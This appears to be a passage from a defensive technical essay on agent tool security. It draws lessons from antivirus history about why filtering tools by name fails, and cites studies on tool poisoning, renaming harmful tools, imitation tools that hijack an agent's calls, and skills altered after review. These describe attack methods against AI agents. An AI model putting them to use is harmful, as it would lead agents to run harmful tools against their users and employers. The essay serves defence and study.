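In the five cases where the signature covered the whole virus, the scanner missed at least 75% of the variants. A signature of that length almost never matches a harmless program, but any change to the virus can break the match. Shorter signatures generally missed fewer variants, but Norton's signature for Lucky2 covered only 6% of the virus and still missed 85% of them. Detection evidently depends on which part of the virus the signature covers as well as on how much.

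Christodorescu and Jha called the state of the art "dismal". They tested only eight viruses, all in one programming language, and they warned readers against ranking the three products by these figures. They did not test harmless programs, so the study did not measure how often false alarms occur. However, one did occur while they were editing the paper. An antivirus program on one of their computers quarantined the document because the section listing the signatures contained lines of virus code.

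Changing only the variable names did little to evade the scanners. McAfee's product still recognised almost all of these variants.

### Detectors that look for meaning

*A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, a 2008 paper, explains that disguise works so well against signatures because signature matching is syntactic and ignores what a program does. In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and three colleagues proposed a detector that instead compares what a program does with templates of malicious behaviour. One template describes a program that unpacks itself, using a loop that reads data from one area of memory and writes to another, and a jump to the newly written area. The instructions and their order can vary, as long as the program has this structure. The detector is provably complete for several common disguises, which means that none of them can hide malware that fits a template.

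Some disguises can defeat detectors that look for malicious behaviour in a program's code. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) rewrote three known worms (malware that spreads over networks) to make them much harder to examine by static analysis, which studies a program's code without running it. Virus scanners failed to identify the rewritten worms. So did a research detector that checked code against a description of malicious behaviour, although it had recognised all three originals.

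They did not run the 2005 detector on the rewritten worms. They argued from its published design that it would fail too, because its templates depend on relationships in the code that the rewriting concealed. This argument is plausible but weaker evidence than a test.

Their more lasting contribution was to construct code for which exact static analysis is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard logic problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Better engineering can defeat a particular disguise but would not remove this obstacle. Undecidability is a further limit, and Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include matching malware against templates in their review of undecidable problems in malware analysis.

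Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders need to supplement static methods with dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs. Most disguises don't work against dynamic analysis because a running program has to carry out its real instructions. They also considered treating heavily disguised code as suspicious, but this would raise false alarms because companies lawfully disguise code to protect their intellectual property.

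These studies describe a progression from matching bytes to analysing code to watching it run. A filter on tool names is more primitive than any of the scanners tested, because it does not examine the program.

### A tool's name is only a label

The bytes in a virus signature are part of the virus, so to avoid a match, the virus writer has to replace them with others that have the same effect. This took a lot of effort for polymorphic viruses. Nachenberg says most of the engines for varying a virus were far more complex than the virus itself.

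A tool's name only connects a definition to an implementation, and any other name could do so equally well. If the office agent's developer changes `delete_records` to `record_tool_5` in both the definition and the application, the tool still deletes the same records. Renaming a tool takes a few seconds, and developers often do it for innocent reasons.

Malware scanners can cope with renaming, as the McAfee result on variable names suggests, when they can examine the rest of the program. A filter that reads only the tool's name has no other evidence to use.

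Names also lack the rarity that made signatures reliable. Antivirus companies picked byte sequences that harmless programs hardly ever contained. "Delete" is an ordinary English word, and honest developers use it to name tools that delete things.

Name-based screening more closely resembles an email filter that blocks attachments by file name. Such a filter can stop a known outbreak in which every message carries a file with the same name, or keep people from sending certain files by mistake. It offers little protection against a sender who knows the rule and renames the file.

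File names matter when other software acts on them. Windows uses a file's extension to decide how to open it, so blocking attachments that end in ".exe" prevents a recipient from running a program just by double-clicking on it. Tool names matter in a similar way inside the application, which is why checking each call against an approved list works. The list enforces a decision that someone has already made about a known tool, whereas searching new names for suspicious words is an attempt to make that decision from the name.

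Descriptions fit the comparison better than names do. In tool poisoning, the instructions hidden in a description are all or much of the attack, so a pattern that matches them matches harmful content. If the same poisoned description appears on several servers, a hash of the text will identify every exact copy with practically no false alarms. As with viruses, the match fails once someone rewrites the text. Unfamiliar wording also accounted for some of the attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli's patterns missed.

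### A definition has to make sense to a model

Virus writers could scramble their code because a processor will run any valid instructions, however unreadable they are to a person. A meaningless tool definition, however, would make the tool hard to use, because the model relies on the text to decide whether to call the tool and with what arguments. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice that a detailed description matters more than anything else to a tool's performance.

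An agent's model has to understand a tool's definition to use the tool, which limits how much the definition can be disguised. If the model can learn from a definition how to delete records, a person or a second model reading it carefully usually can too. This gives defenders an advantage similar to emulation in virus scanning. A scrambled virus has to unscramble itself before it can act, so a scanner that runs it in an emulator for long enough can read the result.

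A word filter gains much less. English has many ways to describe deletion, and a language model understands most of them, along with their equivalents in other languages. A model can follow far more descriptions than any list of words will match, so the advantage applies mainly to semantic checks.

A definition can also be clear but false. A dishonest author needs the model to understand the advertised function, and can leave the harmful part in the code, where the model does not see it. Even an honest definition may not show what a particular call will do. "Runs a query on the database" accurately describes `run_query` whether the next query reads a record or deletes one.

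How much the constraint helps therefore depends on who is misusing the agent. Someone who builds a harmful tool for their own agent has to convey its purpose to the model, but can do so in text other than the definition. Someone who hides harmful behavior in a tool's implementation doesn't need to tell the model about it. When an outsider hijacks an agent that has legitimate tools, the definitions contain nothing that needs disguising.

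### A remote tool may leave no sample

A virus has to put its code on a computer to infect it, so a defender can eventually obtain a copy, however well the author disguises the code. A laboratory can then take the copy apart, emulate it and compare it with others. Cohen's assurance that, for each virus, some scheme can detect it is useful only to a defender who has that virus.

Tools that run on the user's machine are similar to the files that malware scanners check. Their code can be scanned, and a hash can show whether a file has changed since the last review. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer. The client receives the tool definitions and the results of its calls, but not the code, and the operator can replace that code without changing the definitions or documentation. Even if the operator publishes source code, the user can't easily confirm that the server is running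 it.

If `summarise_text` ran on a remote server, the office could use test documents to check the quality of its summaries, but could not see whether the server kept a copy of each document, because that would happen on a machine the office does not control. The office also could not run the tool in an emulator, because it would not have the code.

A defender can limit a remote tool's access more easily than a virus's. A virus on an ordinary computer acts with the full authority of whoever runs the infected program. In Cohen's first experiments, on a shared Unix system, the attacker gained all system rights within an hour in each of five attacks, and within 30 minutes on average. A remote tool starts with only the data the agent sends and any credentials the user has given it. The client software handles every call, so it can withhold a document or refuse a request even when nobody knows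 what the server's code would do.

Missing samples also make it harder for defenders to help each other. Viruses recur because they copy themselves, but a tool spreads only when people install it. Signatures can still work well when many people install the same tool. VirusTotal caught most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues took from public registries, but few of the newly generated ones. Two accounts had published the bulk of the registry skills. If someone writes a tool privately for a single fraud, no laboratory is likely to have seen it before, and a signature for it might never match anything else.

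### Most risky tools have lawful uses

Almost nobody wants the Melissa virus on an office computer, so once a scanner has correctly identified a copy, the same signature can trigger the same response everywhere.

Malware has borderline cases too. Cohen's definition of a virus covers the self-compiling compiler and a program he describes that would save disk space by compressing other programs and attaching itself to them, after asking the user's permission. Evans mentions software that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner chose to install, or something the owner knowingly accepts in exchange for another service. The code might be identical in all three cases.

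Such cases are exceptions among viruses but normal among agent tools, because companies deliberately give agents tools to correct databases, send messages and run commands. The office agent's filter correctly flags `delete_records` as a tool that deletes records. But whether a deletion is worrying depends on who asks for it and which records they mean, and the tool's definition doesn't include that information.

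This also limits how far one organisation's rules can serve another. Antivirus companies could send the same signatures to every customer. A blocklist containing "delete" might suit a team that only answers questions about contracts, but database administrators would have to switch it off to do their work.

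## Renaming: why a name is weak evidence of what a tool does

A blocklist containing "delete" has a more basic problem than getting in the way of database administrators. The person its owners want to stop can often call the tool something else. Set out step by step, the argument against relying on names is:

1. The filter's verdict on a tool depends only on the tool's name.
2. Changing the name leaves the implementation as it was.
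3. The person the owners want to stop can choose the name.
4. At least one of the names this person could choose passes the filter.
5. The filter therefore cannot reliably stop this person.

The office agent's application keeps a table that links each tool's name to the code it runs. Renaming `delete_records` changes one entry:

```python
tools = {"delete_records": remove_rows}   # the filter withholds this tool
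tools = {"record_tool_5": remove_rows}    # the filter lets this tool through
```

Both names run the same function, `remove_rows`. The description can stay as it was, so the model still knows when to use the tool.

The filter is unreliable, but it will still catch people who don't know about it or don't bother to rename anything. How many it catches seems to depend on who named the tools. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) searched the tool names in three benchmarks (standard test sets) for words associated with threats. In Agent Security Bench, 29 of the 36 attackers' tools had such a word in their names, including one called `DNSPoisoning`. In MCPTox, which tests tool poisoning, the share was 2.7%. A filter with the same word list would look excellent on Agent Security Bench and nearly useless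 on MCPTox. Real attackers have little reason to choose names as revealing as those in Agent Security Bench.

A filter can also check more than the name. The YARA rule described earlier, which searches descriptions for "delete" and "cannot be restored", would still flag `record_tool_5`. But the tool's author can usually reword the description too, as long as the model can still interpret it.

### How a name affects the model

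Renaming a tool doesn't change its code, but it can change what the agent does, because the model reads the name. A model might be less likely to call a tool named `DNSPoisoning`. If so, renaming the tool to hide its purpose from a filter would also make the model more likely to call it.

Karamchandani and colleagues measured this effect over 28,904 runs. They kept each benchmark's task, harmful action, environment and scoring rules fixed, and changed only the text the agent reads. They then calculated

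change = attack success rate with the new text − attack success rate with the original text.

The three benchmarks use different kinds of attack. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a separate harmful tool, and the researchers gave neutral names to 32 of these 36 tools, so that `DNSPoisoning` became `DNSConfiguration`. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool with a neutral name, so the researchers added threat-related names. AgentDojo hides instructions in a tool's output that are meant to make the agent misuse an ordinary tool, and the researchers gave the ordinary tool an alarming name and description.

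| Benchmark and change | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, neutral names | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) |
| Agent Security Bench, neutral names | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
| MCPTox, threat-related names | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% | −11.00 (−15.60 to −6.57) |
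| MCPTox, threat-related names | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% | −4.11 (−7.55 to −0.99) |
| AgentDojo, threat-related wording | GPT-4o-mini | 22.74% | 22.24% | −0.50 (−3.65 to +2.51) |

In these figures for Agent Security Bench, an attack counts as successful only if the agent called the harmful tool and never refused.

On the first two benchmarks, attacks succeeded less often when the tool's name suggested a threat, but a further test on MCPTox casts doubt on whether the models understood the warning. The threat-related names were also longer than the originals, had more parts and used capitals differently, so the researchers tried harmless-sounding names that matched them in length, number of tokens and capitalisation. On GPT-5-mini, the matched names lowered attack success by 8.54 points, compared with 11.00 for the threat-related names, and the 2.46-point difference could be due to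 chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly reacted to the matched names, so it may have responded to the threatening words themselves, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Small differences in this study mean little. Two sets of MCPTox runs on GPT-5-mini used identical text and still differed by about two points.

The cause of the effect on Agent Security Bench is also unclear. `DNSConfiguration` sounds less alarming than `DNSPoisoning`, but it also sounds like a tool for a different job. The researchers looked for neutral names that described the same function and resembled the originals in form. Only 10 of the 32 tools had a candidate that passed a blind check, so they did not run the experiment with such names.

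Renaming the tool barely changed AgentDojo's attack success rate, and the agent called the tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs under either name. The agent's success at users' legitimate tasks fell by 5.36 points on tasks that needed the renamed tool, which could mean that alarming names make agents less useful. But it rose by 5.24 points on tasks that did not use the tool, where a new name should have made no difference, so Karamchandani and colleagues treat the drop as only suggestive. All three models in the study are small, and larger models may react differently.

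A tool's name can influence an agent, but a malicious tool author can choose whichever name works better. Karamchandani and colleagues point out that an attacker loses nothing by using a neutral name. They conclude that the original names in Agent Security Bench make attacks look 11.67 to 13.21 points less successful than they could be.

A name blocklist gives dishonest tool authors an incentive to pick neutral names. If they do, the model loses a cue that might have made it refuse. Whether they would is conjecture, because the study did not test how authors respond to filters.

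### Using tools with uninformative names

The available measurements suggest that most models don't need informative names to use tools, so renaming a tool would probably not hinder an attacker much. In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) replaced tool names, and the variable names in the tools' code, with meaningless ones. They then gave four small open models 172 requests, each of which required the model to pick the right function from several and fill in its arguments.

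| Model | Correct calls, original names | Correct calls, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 92% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 84% | 84% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 48% |

Only the smallest model got worse. The others evidently relied on the rest of the definition or on the code, which this experiment provided. In most agents, the model doesn't receive the code, so it may depend on names somewhat more than these results suggest.

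In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every tool's name with a random identifier, so GPT-4o-mini had to choose by description. When several servers offered the same function, a server whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. They did not repeat the test with ordinary names, so the experiment does not measure how those names would have changed the model's choices, but it shows that a model can choose consistently among tools whose names carry no information.

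### Who gets to choose the name

In some kinds of misuse, the person the owners want to stop can choose the tool's name. Users who write their own tools can do this, and so can dishonest authors who publish tools for others.

An outsider who hijacks the office agent through an email, by contrast, can't rename `delete_records`. If the owners withhold the tool by name and the application also refuses calls to it, neither the outsider nor honest employees can use it. In AgentDojo, alarming wording had no measurable effect on hijacking, which suggests that leaving the tool available under a frightening name is no substitute for blocking it.

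An allowlist makes renaming harder because a dishonest author needs a name that is already on the list, but common names make one fairly easy to find. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and recorded 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, which they report as about 73% of the servers. They suggest that many developers name tools after generic functions in their own code, such as `read_file` or `get_data`. A language model helped identify and sort the problems, so the count is best read as an estimate.

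Most of these developers presumably meant no harm. But if an employer's allowlist contains only the entry `read_file`, it approves every server's `read_file`, whoever wrote it. MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers.

### When two servers offer the same tool

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, studied how an agent chooses between a legitimate tool and an imitation. They call it "tool-provider misbinding" when a request meant for one provider goes to a tool controlled by another. The attacker in their experiment only runs a second server that the agent can see, without breaking into anything.

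The legitimate tool fetched a dataset and stored it. The researchers varied the imitation's name, description and inputs to produce 12 versions. They tested each version 50 times on each of five models, using ten phrasings of the request five times each. For five of the versions, the table gives the share of those 50 runs in which the model chose the imitation.

| What the imitation had in common with the legitimate tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
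|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description and inputs | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and inputs | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Name, description and inputs | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

A copied name alone almost never led the models to choose the imitation, evidently because the rest of the definition did not fit the request. When the whole definition matched, three of the five models chose the imitation every time. Guessing between two equivalent tools would select each about half the time, so something else must have influenced the choice, perhaps the order in which the tools appeared.

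Claude Sonnet 5 instead asked the user for clarification in 94% of runs with the full imitation. Asking avoids a silent mistake, but it helps only if the user knows which server is right.

Banning duplicate names would not solve the problem. In another version, the imitation had an unrelated name, accepted the right inputs and had a description claiming official approval. The rate at which models chose it ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 50% for DeepSeek V3. The particular name mattered too. When the researchers repeated this version with five unrelated names, GPT-5.4 chose the imitation in about 25% of runs on average, up from 4%, but never chose it under at least one of the names.

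These results all come from one harmless task in a controlled setting, and Anbiaee and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other tools. Their main point holds whatever the rates are. Nothing in a tool's name, description or schema proves who provides it, because anyone can copy all three.

Namespaces deal with part of this. The client software prefixes each tool's name with the server it came from, so the office agent might have `crm__delete_records` and `helper__delete_records`. The prefix has to come from the client's own record of its connections, because a dishonest operator can also copy the name another server gives itself.

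A trustworthy prefix lets an employer approve one server's `read_file` without approving the others. The model may still choose the wrong server's tool because of how that tool is described, so the application also has to refuse calls to servers the employer has not authorised for the task.

### Names and descriptions that the defender writes

Dolcetti and colleagues tested a stronger form of defender-assigned name, which they call watermarking. The defender has a secret key and uses it to calculate a tag for each approved tool:

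tag = HMAC(secret key, tool name)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a random-looking string, called a tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly calculate the right tag for a new name. The defender adds a tag to each name the model sees and checks the tag in every call before running any code.

The researchers planted a harmful function among the tools and used three kinds of attack to get the models to call it. The watermark check, which runs outside the model, caught every such call before the function ran. The models themselves became little safer. Qwen3 8B still tried to call the function in 95% of runs when the tools' descriptions contained malicious instructions.

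The main drawback is that the model has to copy each tag exactly. When there was no attack, the check wrongly rejected 1% to 3% of calls from three of the models and 50% from Llama 3.2 3B. An ordinary list of approved names in the application would also have blocked the planted function, whose name was not on the list. A tag adds protection beyond that list only when an attacker imitates an approved name without having seen the tagged version, because an attacker who has seen it can copy it.

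Dolcetti and colleagues used meaningless tool names both to measure accuracy and as a defence. They designed the defence against an attack that involves both a tool's description and its code, and it cut that attack's success rate on Qwen3 8B from 74% to 35%. The attack hardly worked on the other models even without the defence. Against simpler attacks through descriptions, meaningless names substantially reduced the success rate on Granite 3.3 but raised it from 12% to 28% on Granite 3.2 and from 23% to 38% on Llama. Changing the names did not remove the malicious instructions, which were in the descriptions.

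A third defence had another language model write a new description for each tool from its code. The attacks through tool descriptions then failed every time on all four models. Like watermarking, this works because the tool's author no longer controls part of the definition. However, a client can't use it on a remote server whose operator doesn't share the code. It also didn't stop malicious instructions in the user's own request. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that no single defence they tried protects against every attack.

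### Signed definitions and pinned hashes

A defender can control which version of a tool definition the agent uses even if someone else wrote it, because digital signatures and pinned hashes can both detect changes to the author's text.

A tool's publisher uses a private key to calculate a digital signature from the tool's definition. (This is unrelated to the signatures in virus scanners.) Client software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character since the publisher signed the definition. An impostor can copy the definition but can't sign an altered one in the publisher's name.

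MCP does not require any of this. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that trust in a server rests on its web address or its location on the user's machine. It recommends signed lists of tools and mutual authentication, in which client and server each prove their identity. It also recommends content-addressed packaging, which identifies a package by a hash of its contents, so a changed package gets a different identifier.

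Pinning doesn't need the publisher's cooperation. The employer reviews a tool and stores a hash of what the reviewer saw. Each time the client loads the tool, it calculates the hash again:

```python
if sha256(definition) != approved_hash[server, tool]:
    return "This definition has changed and needs a new review."
```

Renaming a tool doesn't help an attacker if the client checks tool definitions against an allowlist of hashes. The name is part of the definition, so a renamed tool has a new hash, and the client refuses it until someone approves it. If the client instead used a blocklist of hashes of known harmful definitions, any change to the name would let a harmful tool through.

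A hash covers only the data that went into it, so the check above would not detect new code behind an unchanged definition. If a tool runs on the user's own machine, the client can also hash its code. Docker's practice of tying each local server to an exact version has a similar effect. With a remote server, the client can pin only the definition because it doesn't have the code.

Signatures and pins show that a tool is the one somebody approved, not that it is safe. A dishonest author can sign a harmful tool with a valid key, and if a reviewer missed a problem, pinning keeps the flawed version in use. Every legitimate update to a pinned tool also needs another review, and an organisation that falls behind keeps running old versions with known flaws.

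### Changes after approval

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 on attackers who cloned existing agent skills and later added code to steal credentials. The security company Zenity Labs had found millions of installs, and one family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. An agent that had pinned a harmless early version would have rejected the later one if its software enforced the pin properly. But another security company, AIR, reported in *Plugin4Shell* a flaw that let attackers replace approved plugins in four major coding agents despite pinned hashes, and advised users to update.

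Even when the software works, pinning also fails if the harmful part lies outside the pinned files. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill that offered to design a web page for the user's brand. The skill contained no harmful code but referred the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled. AIR changed that page after the skill had passed its checks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill as safe.

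AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The count is AIR's own, and AIR sells security products. AIR designed the test to be harmless and collected only users' email addresses. Some of AIR's account has independent support. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review through public GitHub records and found the file still available there in September.

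A hash of the skill would have been the same before and after the change, because AIR did not need to edit the skill. A filter on the skill's name would have done no better, because the name accurately described its advertised function.

This can happen even when a skill's author is honest and may have changed nothing. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, September 2026) covers web addresses that developers had used as stand-ins in examples. The company Manifold Security found that some of these addresses now sent visitors to scams, and that they appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub.

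Reviewers can reduce this risk by requiring a skill to include all its instructions and code, so that one hash covers everything. The client can also limit which addresses the agent may contact while using the skill. A skill that looks up today's exchange rates must still read text that nobody could have reviewed in advance, but the employer can approve the source and restrict what the agent may do with the result.

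## Semantic overloading: one plain definition, many possible actions

A pinned hash fixes which version of a definition the agent uses, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from that definition what the tool will do. For example, the office agent's `run_query` tool takes one parameter, a string called `sql`, and its description is "Runs a query on the database". That description is true whether a call reads one record or deletes thousands.

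In semantic overloading, one definition covers many different actions, so reading it is not enough to determine what the tool will do. This can happen even when the tool's name is unchanged and its description is accurate.

Let A be the set of arguments a tool accepts, and C(a) the effect of running its implementation with the arguments a. The reviewer needs to know the set of possible effects,

E = { C(a) : a in A }.

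The reviewer can approve the tool if every effect in E is acceptable and block it if none is. For `run_query`, E contains both harmless lookups and mass deletions, so either verdict is wrong for some calls.

### General-purpose tools and vague descriptions

Some tools are overloaded because they can do many things. The arguments determine what a shell, a code interpreter, a web request tool or a database query tool does. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a tool that runs system commands and creates and edits files. That description is accurate, but a reviewer could not learn even from a longer one which commands the model will run.

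The database tool in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers, is very close to `run_query`. Its description says that it executes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and returns a list of rows. The schema accepts any string, including SQL that changes or deletes data, although a reader of the description might think the tool only reads. The tool's code and the database account determine whether a deletion would succeed, and the definition describes neither.

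Other definitions are overloaded only because their wording is too broad. A tool described as "Processes local files" might count words, convert documents, delete them or upload them, though its code may do just one of these. If it only counts words, the description "Counts the words in each text file in the reports folder, without changing the files" would remove the ambiguity, but no rewording could do this for a shell.

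Vague descriptions are also hard to prove false. Almost any code that handles files fits "Processes local files", so a check for mismatches between descriptions and code, the problem Shi and colleagues study, would find little. MCP allows such wording because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it deliberately leaves descriptions loosely constrained. They add that an overly general description can make a model pick the wrong tool. This gives honest tool developers a practical reason to be specific, but a dishonest developer may accept fewer correct calls in exchange for a description that is never false.

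### How common general-purpose tools are

The best available count comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model labelled each server "narrow-purpose" if it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, and "general-purpose" if it gave access to an unconstrained one, such as a web browser or a system that runs arbitrary code.

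| Measure | General-purpose share |
|---|---|
| Published tools | 14.3% |
| Published servers | About 21% |
| Downloads over the whole period | 45.4% |
| Monthly downloads, from start to end of the period | Rose from 41% to 50% |

A screener that judged every narrow tool perfectly would therefore cover about 86% of published tools but only 55% of downloads. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that act on their environment, and 95% of downloaded tools for reading data were narrow.

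These figures are rough. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and downloads count installations rather than tool calls. Six experts agreed with the model's narrow-or-general labels 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance.

The label also measures something slightly different from semantic overloading. It describes the environment a server opens up, so a tool that runs any query on a single database might well count as narrow, while every tool on a browser server counts as general, even one that only takes a screenshot. The count also leaves out shells built into coding agents, because they are not MCP servers. The true share of overloaded definitions could be higher or lower than 14%, but the trend in downloads is a bad sign for efforts to govern agents by their lists of tools.

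Stein similarly contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, which has a clear risk profile, with a browser tool, which can download both a file the user needs and malware. Claude Code's settings can permit or block a specific tool outright, but users must review calls to a potentially risky general-purpose tool. Stein expects this review to become arduous as such tools spread.

### Narrowing `run_query`

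The owners of the office agent can make the definition informative again by replacing the free string with a short list of operations:

```json
{
  "name": "run_query",
  "description": "Looks up customer contracts. Cannot change them.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "operation": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["count_contracts", "list_contracts", "get_end_date"]
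      },
      "customer": { "type": "string" },
      "month": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12 }
    },
    "required": ["operation"]
  }
}
```

The application now holds a fixed query for each of the three operations and fills in only the customer or the month. Many calls are still possible, but a reviewer can read the code for all three operations in a few minutes. With the free string, the tool can run any statement the database account is allowed to run.

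This makes the tool less flexible. An employee cannot use it to find out which customers with contracts ending in March also complained last year, because no operation joins contracts to complaints. A developer has to add one, and then someone has to review it.

Restricting the account costs less flexibility, because the model can still write its own queries. The two methods compare as follows.

| Version of `run_query` | What it can do | What the office loses |
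|---|---|---|
| Any SQL, full account | Anything the account may do, including deletion | Nothing |
| Any SQL, account that can only read | Read every table, including payroll | Corrections to records |
| Any SQL, account that can only read the contracts table | Read contracts | Questions that need other tables |
| Three listed operations | Three kinds of lookup | Every question nobody anticipated |

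The definition can be identical in the first three rows. The restriction is in the database, so a screener who reads only the definition can't tell whether the tool could erase the company's records.

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers this choice for its MCP server. Its `execute_sql` tool normally runs whatever query the model writes. In read-only mode, which Supabase recommends as the default, the same tool runs queries as a database user that can't write, and the server switches off its other tools that make changes. The office agent's word filter would block `execute_sql` in either mode, because the name contains "exec", but would let through a `run_query` tool with full permissions.

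Many people don't choose the restricted version when they have the option. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode.

A practitioner's guide, Barking Iguana's *Designing Safe Tool Schemas for an AgentCore Gateway*, applies the same reasoning to a help desk whose agent can issue refunds. It contrasts `refundOrder`, which takes an order number, with `runAccountAction`, which takes the name of an action and a free-form payload. A reviewer can name the worst thing one call to `refundOrder` can do. The tool has no amount parameter because the refund always equals the order total, so the model has no reason to choose a figure.

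The guide also warns developers that a schema may restrict less than they think. On Amazon's AgentCore gateway, one common way of attaching a tool has no field for a list of allowed values. A developer can write "one of: damaged, missing, late, quality" in the description, but the model may not follow it, and the gateway will pass on any other string. Another way of attaching a tool accepts a list, but Amazon does not name this as a supported feature, so the guide recommends also checking the value in the tool's code.

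Some general-purpose tools can be split up without losing much. Anthropic's *Tool reference* describes toolsets for operating a computer or a browser, made up of separately named tools that a developer can disable individually. Disabling the tool that runs JavaScript, for example, removes an obvious source of overloading. But a tool that only clicks is still overloaded, because one click might open a menu and the next might confirm a payment.

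### Moving the word list to the arguments

If the definition of `run_query` doesn't determine what a call will do, the owners could check the call instead. Their client software might search the `sql` argument for "delete" and reject any call that contains it.

Filtering queries by keyword has the same problems as filtering tools by name. Suppose an employee asks which contracts belong to customers with deleted accounts, and the model writes a query with the condition `status = 'deleted'`. The filter blocks the query even though it only reads data. It is just as likely to miss a query that changes data. SQL has more than one way to express most changes, so the keyword list would have to anticipate them all. An outsider who has hijacked the agent can also influence how the model words the query, much as a dishonest author can choose a tool's name.

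When the argument is a program, as with a code interpreter, Rice's theorem also applies, so no checker can determine in every case whether running the program would delete a record.

A call's argument is still better evidence than the tool's name, because the argument helps determine what the call does. Searching arguments for certain words may also catch mistakes fairly well, since a model that is about to erase a table because it misread a request is unlikely to disguise the database statement.

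Checking the type of statement works better than matching words. The documentation for duckdb-mcp, a server for the DuckDB database, describes separate settings for statements that change data, alter the database's structure, load outside code, attach other databases or change settings. The last three types stay off by default even when the owner has enabled the general execution tool. Such a rule treats a query that only mentions a deleted account as a read. But this approach requires software that can classify statements in the query language, and nothing comparable exists for arbitrary programs or the buttons on a web page.

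Much of the surrounding software still makes decisions about the tool as a whole. The "destructive" annotation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a fixed label, so an accurate label for an unrestricted `run_query` has to warn of destructive changes. A client that asks for confirmation before running any tool with that warning would then interrupt the employee who wants a list of March contracts. A group of companies within MCP is considering whether software should determine some annotations at run time instead.

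The July 2026 version of the standard makes it easier to check tool names and to ask users about individual calls. Clients that use a remote server must now put the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this should let gateways authorise calls without parsing the body. A gateway that checks only the name in the header will read `run_query` whatever the query is. The release also gives servers a simpler way to pause a call and ask the user a question. Supabase plans to use this for queries that would delete data, which its server can identify because it receives the query itself.

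### Definitions the model loads on demand

Developers are also moving towards designs in which the model starts with a few general tools and finds specific ones later. They do this mostly to save tokens. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that definitions from five common servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and warns that models choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50.

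With tool search, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. It searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the remaining tools, and Anthropic's interface inserts the full definitions of the matches, up to five by default. This typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by more than 85%.

The developer's application still sends every tool definition with each request, including those of up to 10,000 deferred tools, because Anthropic's servers need them to run the search. A filter on the whole request can therefore check every definition before the model reads any of them, while a filter that checks only the model's initial instructions would miss nearly all of them.

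### Agents that write code to call tools

Another way to save tokens is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. To check whether 20 employees stayed within their travel budgets, a model would normally make 20 separate calls and read thousands of expense items. With Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, it writes one script that makes all 20 calls and returns only the names of employees who overspent. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, this cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. On tasks that needed only one or two calls at a time, it cost about 8% more.

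Name checks still work in this design. When the script calls a tool, it pauses, and the application receives the tool's name and arguments as it would for an ordinary call. The application can then refuse a call to `delete_records`. It has to check the arguments itself, however, because Anthropic's strict mode, which guarantees that arguments match the schema, isn't available for tools called from code.

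In November 2025, Anthropic described a design that gives a screener less information. The developer turns each MCP tool into a code file, and the model browses these files, reads the ones it needs and writes a program that uses them. In Anthropic's example, this reduced 150,000 tokens of definitions to 2,000. The first request only needs to contain a general tool for running code, and the specific definitions are stored in the environment where that code runs.

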